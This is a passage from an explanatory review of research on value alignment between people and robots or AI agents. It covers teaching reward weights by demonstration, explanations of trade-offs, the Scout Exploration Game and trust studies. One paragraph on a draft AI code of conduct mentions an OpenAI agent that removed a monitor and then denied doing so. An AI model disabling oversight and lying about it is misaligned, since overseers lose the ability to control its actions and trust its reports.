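The car weighed distance from other cars against smooth driving and progress towards its goal. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, so that scene doesn't help a learner tell them apart. A scene where the car speeds up and merges in front of another car reveals more about its priorities. A program chose from 21,216 possible highway scenes, picking those that would most increase a learner's belief in the correct weights.

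To do this, the program needed a model of the learner. A perfect learner would need only one example, because every other set of weights the program considered would have produced at least a slightly different path in the scene it picked. People can't detect such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five models of an imperfect learner. One such learner ruled out a set of weights only if it would have led to a path that looked clearly different.

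The researchers tested the six models on 191 people, 161 of whom passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen under one model. Then, in each of six new scenes, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style. Examples chosen for the learner who notices only clear differences worked significantly better than the single example chosen for the perfect learner (*p* = 0.025). Most of the other models brought little improvement. The researchers singled out this model after seeing the scores, so the *p*-value overstates the evidence. Its examples also did not work significantly better than eight randomly picked scenes, which the researchers showed to another 33 people.

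The number of examples people saw made almost no difference to their scores (a correlation of 0.03), but the mix of examples made a large difference. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They seem to have learned the car's habit without learning the priority that produced it. In scenes where the car merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging.

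In a third study, with 63 people, the examples covered every type of manoeuvre. This time the chosen examples did work better than the random ones, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The coordinator needs the same variety, because if she sees the drone choose plan A but never plan D, she may conclude that it always hurries.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to account for what the learner already expects. Their delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step. In the first example, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, so the learner can infer that the mud penalty is at least that of two steps. She may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. In the next example, avoiding the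 mud would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. This should surprise her, and it shows that the mud penalty is at most that of four steps.

The program finds such examples by simulating the learner. It samples sets of weights that fit everything she has seen, works out what she would expect the robot to do under each, and shows her the example that rules out the most sets of weights. The researchers' older method compared each example only with paths that depart from the robot's route by one action. Some of those paths make no sense to a person, such as one that avoids the first patch of mud and then drives through the next.

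The experiment assigned 216 people to four groups. Half of them saw examples based on their likely expectations, and half saw examples chosen by the older method. Within each half, some saw examples that introduced the robot's priorities gradually, two at a time before all three together. The researchers told everyone which features mattered but not their weights, and disguised mud and other objects as abstract shapes. Participants then had to draw the robot's best path in new layouts. The table shows how often they got it right:

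| Examples | Priorities introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Older method | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Based on expectations | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Based on expectations | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Overall, the groups did not differ significantly. When Lee and colleagues combined the groups in pairs, examples based on expectations raised scores on hard tests (44% against 37%) but lowered them on easy ones (83% against 90%). In the table, the drop on easy tests appears to come from the group that saw all the priorities at once. People who saw surprising examples in a gradual order did as well as anyone on the easy tests, but they reported the most mental effort.

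Even the best group failed more than half of the hard tests after watching five to seven examples for each robot. Each robot had only three priorities, and a search drone would probably have more. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, later added tests to the teaching so that the program could update its model of the learner and adapt the next example to that learner.

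People can also draw the wrong lessons from watching an agent. Gombolay cites an experiment in which people became worse at teaching a robot when they saw only its attempts at the task. Such results are a reason to tell people the agent's priorities as well as demonstrate them.

### Stating weights and explaining trade-offs

The drone could say "I give up three rooms to save two minutes", which would be easier to use than a report of its weights, "time 0.6, rooms 0.4". The weights are precise, but they mean little without their units. Here they mean that a minute is worth one and a half rooms. If the designers had measured time in seconds, the same drone would give time a weight of only about 0.02. The coordinator would also have to do arithmetic to predict a choice, because it is not obvious from the weights alone that plan A scores 3.8 and plan B scores 3.6.

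*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function and tested how well people understood it. People understood the function less well and had a higher workload when it had more features. Stating the reward directly worked well however complex the function was, but giving people all or nearly all of the information was associated with a higher workload.

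The next best approach was abstraction, which replaces many details with a few broader ones. For complex functions, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

Whether an agent can abstract its values depends on whether they follow a pattern. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) describes two grids for testing this. In one, a single square has the highest reward and the others lose value with distance from it, so one sentence about distance covers the whole grid. In the other, the rewards are random, so neighbouring squares may have nothing in common. Similarly, the drone can tell the coordinator in a few words that it ranks rooms by their distance from the stairwell, but if it ranks them by who was working late, she may need the full list of rooms.

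Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, extended these experiments by varying how many tasks people did at once and how many agents they worked with. The results again suggested a trade-off between complete information and low workload, and showed that an abstraction has to suit the task and the person. People rated situations with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few with complicated ones.

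The thesis also addresses how to measure whether someone understands a reward function. Sanneman proposed four measures, tested them on people, and used factor analysis to see which scores varied together. The two resulting components were feature alignment, which is how closely the person's features and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment, which is how closely the behaviour the person considers best matches the agent's.

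The drone example shows why one score is not enough. The drone's true weight on time is 0.6, and it prefers plan A to plan B at any weight above 4/7 (about 0.57). A coordinator who believes the weight is 0.9 will correctly predict plan A, while one who believes it is 0.55 will wrongly predict plan B, although her estimate is much closer. Huang and colleagues tested people's predictions, as did Lee and colleagues, so their results show less about whether people had learned the weights.

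A third approach is to explain one trade-off at a time. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a plan by contrasting it with alternatives that balance the goals differently. The drone might report, "Plan B would cover four more rooms but take three minutes longer, and I prioritized saving those three minutes." This sentence contains no more information about *w* than the choice of plan A did, but the coordinator no longer has to know that plan B existed or work out what the drone gave up.

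These approaches can work together. Lee and colleagues cite the experiment by Sukkerd's group as evidence that people understand a robot better when examples accompany the numbers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people described an agent that played a strategy game, and some of them had seen bars showing the separate rewards behind its decisions. Of the 46 people who mentioned that it was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the rewards. One of them described a priority of the agent, writing that it gave future damage to allies "a rather large negative value".

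An explanation can also reveal an agent's priorities before any situation tests them. Mahmud and colleagues have a person ask a self-driving car to explain its reward for a scene with a pedestrian and a dog. If the car reports that the dog contributes almost nothing to the reward, the person can see the problem even though the car would stop correctly in that scene. The car then offers explanations from other reward functions that fit its training, and the person picks the one closest to what she meant. The method depends on the person thinking to ask about a scene with a dog, but in the experiments, adding more driving examples did not reliably improve the learned function either.

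An accurate account of the weights also doesn't show that they are the right ones. Reward functions are hard to design and equally hard to check, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. If the coordinator finds a mistake, she needs a way to correct it. The Scout Exploration Game tests this kind of exchange, in which agents learn a person's priorities while explaining their own.

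### Explanations that cite moral values

Moral values are harder to infer from choices because some are limits an agent won't cross, rather than weights it trades off against other goals. Suppose the drone refuses to film inside a clinic even when filming would save ten minutes. The coordinator learns that it values patients' privacy at ten minutes or more, but not whether it has a fixed rule or would give way at twenty. No number of refusals can settle this, so she could learn more if the drone stated its reason.

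Research finds that people explain their choices by citing their beliefs, desires and values. Michael Winikoff and colleagues gave this way of explaining choices to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and current plans. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) illustrates the method with an agent that fetches coffee. It can get poor free coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop.

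The agent's options form a tree, with the goal at the top and actions at the bottom. To explain an action, the software collects the goals above it, the conditions that made it possible and the conditions that ruled out other branches. If the agent could have taken another branch, the software adds that the agent valued that branch less.

Suppose Ann is out, and the agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. When asked why it picked up the card, it gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two of these reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred using its own.

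This kind of explanation separates what the agent could not do from what it chose not to do. The agent could not use Ann's office because she was away. It could have used the shop, which was open, but it preferred the kitchen. The coordinator also needs to know whether the drone skipped plan B because of its priorities or because its battery ruled that plan out.

The preference for kitchen coffee isn't a moral one, and a preference alone doesn't explain why the agent holds it. Winikoff notes that designers can add each option's effects on values to the tree, so that the agent can explain why it prefers one option. Designers could include moral values in the same way. After finding an injured person, the drone might report, "I could have sent the picture to every crew, but I sent it only to you, to protect the person's privacy." The drone can give this reason only if a designer has recorded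 how each option affects privacy.

Winikoff tested the explanations on people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw shorter ones that contrasted the action with an alternative, and a third saw none. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses and excluded those with failed attention checks or inconsistent answers about trust.

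People preferred the shorter explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The shorter explanations led to higher trust than the full ones. In two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or too complex. A short explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one scenario, the short explanation covered why the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air but left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip.

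The experiment doesn't show whether citing values helps, because no group saw the same explanations without the values. Participants also rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what the machine would do next. Gombolay warns that people may prefer explanations that serve them badly, so a preference for an explanation is weak evidence that anyone learned an agent's values from it.

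Developers of language models also publish written statements of values. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft sets clear priorities for when goals conflict, but it describes what the developers intend, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it was published. Even a model trained on such a code may not follow it. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor and then denied it was presumably not behaving as its developers intended. A team could test whether its agent follows such a code by giving it a harmless task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and seeing whether it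 stops.

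## Learning values in both directions in the Scout Exploration Game

If the coordinator wants coverage but finds that the drone puts speed first, she has to change its priorities. During a fire, she may only have time to approve or reject the plans it sends her. The drone then has to infer her priorities from a few answers, and she has to work out what it has inferred so far. When both succeed, researchers call it bidirectional value alignment. "Values" here means task priorities.

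*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer game built to test whether people and robots can learn each other's values within a single short task.

### The game

A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. The contents of a tile stay hidden until a scout comes close. The scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices that may be bombs, explore tiles and collect resources (gold bricks). These goals compete because a detour for gold takes time.

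The commander's screen shows a percentage weight for each of the four goals, and the weights add up to 100%. Gao (2022) explains in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* that the team's overall score is the sum of its scores on the four goals, each multiplied by its weight. The scouts can't see the weights and start by giving every goal 25%. The researchers used seven sets of weights. One goal dominated in four of them, two goals were equally important in another two, and the last set gave weight to every goal except resources.

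In each round, three scouts each propose a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. After a rejection, it updates its weights and picks a new route without asking again. If the scouts could keep proposing routes until the commander agreed, she would in effect be steering them herself. Games lasted about 16 rounds, so the scouts had fewer than 50 yes-or-no answers to learn from.

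In *Communicative Learning*, a dissertation that covers the same experiment, Yuan (2022) distinguishes the commander's true weights, the scouts' estimate of them, and the commander's estimate of what the scouts have inferred. The scouts have no priorities of their own and act on their current estimate. The commander's feedback should move that estimate towards the true weights, and the scouts' explanations should help her understand accurately what they have inferred. One-way methods, such as using chosen examples to teach people a car's driving style, address only the person's understanding of an agent whose priorities stay fixed.

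### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The game has the structure of a problem formalized in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In this problem, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, determined by a reward function that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

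In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. But acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. When the person and the robot share the reward, the person benefits from teaching, so designers don't have to program teaching as a separate goal.

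Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51:

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
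| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are the efficient choice for the person alone, but they lead the robot to overestimate how much she prefers staples. By giving up 0.02 in reward, she gains about four more from the robot's work. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, a robot also estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

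The best strategies in this theory assume that the person and the robot can agree beforehand on how to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) uses a more realistic model of the person, who usually but not always picks the better action and considers what the robot will infer from it. The robot expects this. In the paper's simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she ignores its inferences learns too little from the wait and fails to make the soup. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

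With four possible recipes, the simulated pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected to be taught, compared with 46% with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage mostly disappeared when the simulated person chose much more randomly (29% against 24%).

The model of Fisac and colleagues also assumes that the person can tell what the robot currently believes. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that people may find this too hard to track, and suggests that the agent report its current understanding of the reward. The scouts do this through their explanations.

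### How the scouts learn from feedback

The scouts' software scores plans with the same weighted sum, using its current estimate of the weights. For each proposed route, it compares the results on each goal of plans that include the route with those of plans that don't. If **d** is the list of differences and **w** the list of current weights, the software takes the chance that the commander will accept the route to be

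*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β **w**·**d**)).

Here **w**·**d** is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching difference. The logistic function gives 50% when the route makes no difference to the weighted score and rises towards 100% as the route gets better. The strength β describes how reliably the commander picks the better option.

After the commander answers, the new weights are

**w** + ηβ(*a* − *P*)**d**,

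where *a* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An acceptance therefore raises the weights of the goals that the route helps and lowers the weights of those it harms.

In a hypothetical first round, a scout proposes a fast route that skips a suspicious device and some gold. The strength is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
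|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference the route makes | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Change after acceptance | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| New weight | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the gain in time balances the two losses, so the expected chance of acceptance is 50%. The commander accepts, and the software changes each weight by the corresponding difference multiplied by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. A rejection would have moved the weights by the same amount in the opposite direction, to 0.15, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30. The weight on exploration stays the same in either case because the route doesn't affect exploration.

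If the scout then proposes an identical route, its predicted probability of acceptance is 57%. Another yes would raise the weight on time by 0.085, while a no would lower it by 0.115, because less likely answers change the weights more. The software also has to keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, which they already do in this example.

In a second step, the scouts consider why the commander gave this answer and not another. Yuan and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, where if someone says they like warm coffee, a listener can infer that they don't want it hot, since otherwise they would have said "hot". The commander can accept or reject each of three routes, so she has eight possible answers. The software calculates where each answer would move the weights in the first step, and assumes that she tends to pick the one that brings them closest to their true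 values. It then moves the weights further towards what her actual answer favours compared with the average answer she might have given.

This calculation needs the true weights, which the scouts don't have, so the software uses the result of the first step instead. In the example, if the strength of the second step is also 1, the weights move from (0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20) to about (0.37, 0.19, 0.25, 0.19). With a single proposal, the second step can only push the weights further in the same direction, but with three it can also change how much each proposal counts. Because the second step treats the scouts' guess as the true weights, it also amplifies the effect of a careless answer.

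The idea comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner who knows that a helpful teacher picked the examples learns faster than one who treats them as random. The reasoning could go on forever, with the commander thinking about how the scouts think about her. In the scout game, the researchers stop after assuming that the commander understands the first step and the scouts know that she does. The experiment can't show how much the second step contributes, because the scouts in every group used both steps.

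### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts propose whichever plan scores best under their current estimate of the weights, although they could learn the weights faster by proposing the most informative routes.

Yuan and colleagues chose this rule because the commander also learns what the scouts believe from their proposals. The most informative proposal is usually one the scouts are very unsure about, so it can make them seem unreliable and misrepresent their priorities. If the drone proposed a slow, thorough search only to see whether the coordinator would reject it, she might conclude that it already favoured coverage.

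A sincere proposal also makes mistakes visible. If bombs matter a great deal and all three scouts propose routes that ignore suspicious devices, the commander can see that their weights are wrong and reject the routes without knowing the exact numbers.

The scouts probably learn less under this policy, because they are more likely to expect the commander to accept a plan they think is good, and an expected answer changes the weights less. The researchers had no comparison group in which the scouts made more informative proposals, so it is unclear whether the benefit to the commander outweighs the lost information.

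### What the explanations changed

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups that saw different explanations, and analysed data from 45 people in each. The table also shows the correlation between the weights the scouts inferred and the true weights.

| Group | What the scouts told the commander | Correlation | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The proposed route | About 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
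| Brief explanation | The route and its main benefit, for example that it was among the best 1% for saving time | About 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | The same, plus what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights were changing | About 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

Participants rated their satisfaction after each round, and the software used these ratings to adjust the form of later explanations. It also shortened messages when repeating them. Every two rounds, participants moved four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using.

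The correlation is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of the goals in two lists. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts put about 4.5 pairs in the right order on average, compared with 4.2 for a correlation of 0.4 and 3.6 for 0.2. A random order would get three right on average. These conversions are rough because some of the true weights were equal and had no right order. Yuan and colleagues report that, a quarter of the way through the game, the scouts in all groups correctly ranked "at least 60%" of the goals' importance. If that refers to pairs, it matches a correlation of 0.2 and is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

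The scouts used the same learning software in every group, so explanations could improve their estimates only by changing how people answered. The explanations seem to have had that effect. A quarter of the way through, the scouts' estimates already differed significantly between the groups and were better when people saw explanations. The difference lasted to the end (*p* < 0.001 at every check). But full explanations did not help the scouts significantly more than brief ones.

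From halfway through the game, people who saw full explanations estimated the scouts' weights better than people who saw brief explanations (*p* between 0.019 and 0.031) and much better than people who saw proposals with no explanation (*p* < 0.001). The brief-explanation group did better than the no-explanation group only at the end (*p* = 0.026).

Without explanations, people's estimates showed no improvement over the game (*p* = 0.776), even though they had seen about 15 rounds of proposals. Their task was harder than judging an agent with fixed priorities, because the weights changed as the scouts learned. People who saw full explanations read about these changes on the screen and may have just remembered them, as people may have done with the Autonomous Squad Member's forecasts. The experiment didn't test whether they could predict the scouts' next routes.

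Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why a better understanding of the scouts didn't make people better teachers. People may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail. Or they may not have needed it, because the best of the eight possible answers was often easy to find. A commander who knows that bombs matter can reject a route that skips them without knowing how much weight the scouts give to time. Letting commanders say why they rejected a route might show which reason is right. In this version of the game, full explanations added about ten minutes without a clear benefit to the scouts' learning.

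Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people may have trusted them regardless of what they explained.

### Understanding an agent and teaching it

A later simulation also found that knowing what an agent believes isn't enough to teach it well. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, dropped Fisac and colleagues' assumption that the person knows the robot's beliefs. The simulated person instead estimates these beliefs from the robot's actions, using a technique called a particle filter. She keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes, checks how well each one explains its latest action, and replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. In simulated cooking and grid-navigation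 tasks, the robot learned the person's preferences better with this method than with three earlier ones.

The researchers then varied how reliably the simulated person chose the best action. When her choices were close to random, neither she nor the robot learned what they needed to. At the three higher settings, her estimate came to match the robot's beliefs after about 260 steps at the lowest, 140 at the middle one and 80 at the highest. Yet the robot learned her true preferences less well at the highest setting than at the middle one. Li, Shi and colleagues infer that a highly rational person is worse at choosing actions that teach.

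This fits the result for full explanations in the Scout Exploration Game, where people understood the scouts better but didn't teach them better. The cause may be different, since no real people took part in the simulation. The number of steps is also a practical problem. Even 80 steps is five times the number of rounds in a typical scout game, and a coordinator at a fire could hardly respond to that many proposals.

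### From the game to a real team

The commanders were psychology students and others from university participant pools, who took part for course credit. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 later failed an attention check. The researchers then removed 13 more because their alignment results were unusually high or low at some point in the game. Seven were from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. Removing people because of the result under study can change the averages and make differences look more certain than they are. The researchers have published their data, so others can check how much the removals affected the results.

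The researchers also assigned the commanders' values. They could then score the scouts' estimates against a known answer, but this removed much of the difficulty of a real team. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) contrasts this setup with one where the person and the robot each have their own reward function and neither is the true one.

Assigned percentages also invite the objection that the commander could have solved the scouts' problem at once if the game had let her send them the four numbers. Yuan and colleagues reply that people's needs are too varied to program in advance, and that people and machines may represent values in ways that are hard to translate. This reply is more convincing for the coordinator than for the commander, because the coordinator may never have thought of her priorities as percentages, although she can recognise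 a bad search plan. Her priorities may also change during the search, as they did when she heard about the night shift, whereas the true weights in the game stayed the same throughout.

A real task may have many more than four priorities, and they may not combine by simple addition. Yuan and colleagues say their method can be adapted to other value functions, but the experiment tested only the weighted sum.

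The results also don't show whether better alignment helped the team do its job. The scouts' inferred weights can have a perfect rank correlation with the true weights and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the true weights for time, bombs, exploration and resources are 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and the scouts have inferred 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which is the same order. For a detour that loses one unit of time and gains two units of bomb investigation, the scouts would calculate a net benefit of 0.20, while the true weights give a net loss of 0.69. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

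## Whether shared values make people trust an agent

Colorado residents who felt that a federal agency shared their values put more trust in its handling of wildfires. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, cite this and similar findings as a reason to expect that people will also trust an agent more if it shares their values. The Scout Exploration Game showed no effect on trust, but it varied only the scouts' explanations, so its result isn't evidence against this.

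An agent has values similar to a person's if it ranks goals as she does. Whether she sees its values as similar depends on what she believes about it. The agent is worth relying on if following it serves the task well, and this can be true even if it shares none of her values.

Suppose two drones advise the coordinator on stairwells. The travel times are as before (four minutes by the near stairwell if it is clear, 40 if it isn't, ten by the far one), so her break-even point is still about 83%. The matched drone weighs these times exactly as she does, but its sensor is faulty and it mistakes half of the worst stairwells for good ones. The accurate drone has a working sensor but puts speed first. It treats the 40-minute setback as if it were only 20 minutes, so it recommends the near stairwell whenever the chance is above about 63%. Over 100 invented stairwells, they would advise as follows:

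| Chance that the near stairwell is clear | Number of stairwells | Best choice for her | Matched drone | Accurate drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | Near | Near | Near |
| 70% | 20 | Far | Far | Near |
| 30% | 40 | Far | Near for 20, far for 20 | Far |
| Wrong recommendations | | | 20 | 20 |
| Expected time lost | | | 384 minutes | 96 minutes |

The drones are wrong equally often, but the matched drone's mistakes waste four times as much time because it sends crews to stairwells that are probably blocked. The accurate drone is wrong only in borderline cases. A larger difference in priorities could reverse the result. A drone that always recommended the near stairwell would lose 864 minutes, however good its sensor.

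A coordinator who judged the drones by their priorities alone would trust the wrong one. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) uses a model from research on organisations in which trust rests on beliefs about ability, benevolence (goodwill) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Shared priorities might make the matched drone seem benevolent, but its fault is one of ability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties warranted trust to a particular contract, which is something specific that the person counts on the system to do. The coordinator could therefore have good reason to trust the matched drone to weigh risks as she would, but no good reason to trust its reading of a smoky stairwell.

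### Perceived similarity

In the 2021 experiment, 89 people imagined rescuing a hostage with advice from five agents in turn. They first filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, for each person. One agent promoted the person's top two values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the bottom two.

Every agent reported finding traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. Their values appeared only in the rest of the advice. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told people to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let them choose their equipment.

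Contrary to the study's design, people rated the agents built on their third to sixth values as more similar to themselves than the agent built on their top two. The researchers therefore used each person's own rating of an agent's similarity, rather than the designed level, and compared it with their trust in that agent. Similarity and trust were positively correlated (Kendall correlation of 0.46), and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose the agent they had ranked highest on both to take into the building.

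This shows only that trust correlates with the perception that an agent shares one's values. Someone who likes an agent's advice may decide afterwards that it shares her values. Participants also had no way to tell whether an agent was any good, since the facts were identical and nobody learned how the rescue ended. One participant trusted an agent that "thinks the same way as me" because he expected it to support his decisions, which would be a poor reason to trust it if his decisions were bad.

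When the second agent beat the first in the failed design, it had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security, while the first had promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that people responded to the values that mattered for saving a hostage, regardless of which values they had ranked highest in general. If so, a designer can't make a drone seem like-minded by copying the coordinator's answers to a general questionnaire.

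*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) reports a similar test without people. Language model agents, each given a value from the same theory, rated one another. Agents with more similar values gave each other higher scores for trust and closeness, regardless of the dialogue's language or topic. Language models learn from text in which people often trust those who resemble them, so the agents may just have reproduced that pattern. The simulation provides little evidence about whether a person would trust such an agent.

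### A robot that learns its partner's priorities

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people trust a robot more when its behaviour reflects values similar to their own. Students searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a separate program recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. Going in without it meant losing five points of health if a gunman was there. The student made the final choice, then rated their trust in the recommendations.

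Unlike the scout game, the task had no assigned weights. Each student decided how much health was worth in time, and the program tried to learn this from their choices. It assumed that a person follows a recommendation with probability

*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*,

where *t* is their trust, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the chance that they would have picked that action anyway.

This assumption has the odd consequence that the more people trust the program, the less it learns from their agreement. Suppose a student is equally likely to put health first (*q* = 0.8 for using the armoured robot) or time first (*q* = 0.2), and the program recommends the armoured robot. If trust is 0.5, an acceptance raises the probability that the student puts health first from 50% to 60%, and a refusal lowers it to 20%. If trust is 0.9, a refusal still lowers it to 20%, but an acceptance raises it to only about 52%.

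Every student completed three missions, each with a different version of the program. The non-learner assumed that the student shared its priorities. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's priorities and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The adaptive learner adopted the student's priorities.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. With 30 students, the program started from a good guess of their priorities based on earlier data from similar students. With another 24, it started by treating every possible weighting as equally likely.

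| Starting guess | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Good | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Poor | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Poor | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
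| Poor | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Poor | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting after a poor start raised students' trust in the program, their agreement with it and their intention to rely on it, and lowered their workload. After a good start, adapting had no significant benefit, and students intended to rely on the adaptive learner less than on the non-learner (*p* = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable, but they didn't test this.

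So live learning seems to have been one way to reach a good match, and a sensible default was another. After a poor start, live learning was also compared with weak alternatives. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* reports an early version with 12 students, in which the programs that didn't adapt took their fixed priorities from the same uninformed guess. Most people cared more about health than that guess assumed.

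Team performance, which combined the health and time left according to each student's stated priorities, did not differ significantly in either experiment. Students could see the threat level and the search times, so they could override advice that didn't suit them. After a poor start, they did this about 12 times in 40 with the programs that didn't adapt. They also believed they performed better with the adaptive learner, but their scores weren't significantly higher. Their extra trust in it still had some basis, because its advice fitted their priorities better.

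*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) adds, based on simulation, that alignment matters for trust mainly when risk is high. The simulated person's trust rises when the recommended action turns out at least as well, by that person's own priorities, as the alternative would have, and falls otherwise. If three sites in ten hold a gunman, advice to go in unprotected turns out well seven times in ten, even for a cautious person. If seven sites in ten hold one, the same advice turns out badly for that person seven times in ten, and trust falls sharply.

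The same rule can lower trust in an agent that shares the person's values. Trust was generally low when the simulated person and robot were both extremely cautious. The person chose by expected results but judged the robot by actual results, so the armoured robot looked like a waste of time after a site turned out to have no gunman.

None of these experiments tested the effect of risk on real people. The chapter's user study had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites throughout and included no low-risk version for comparison. Its figures are identical to those from the study of 24 students above, so it does not independently confirm that result.

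### Stated intentions and principles

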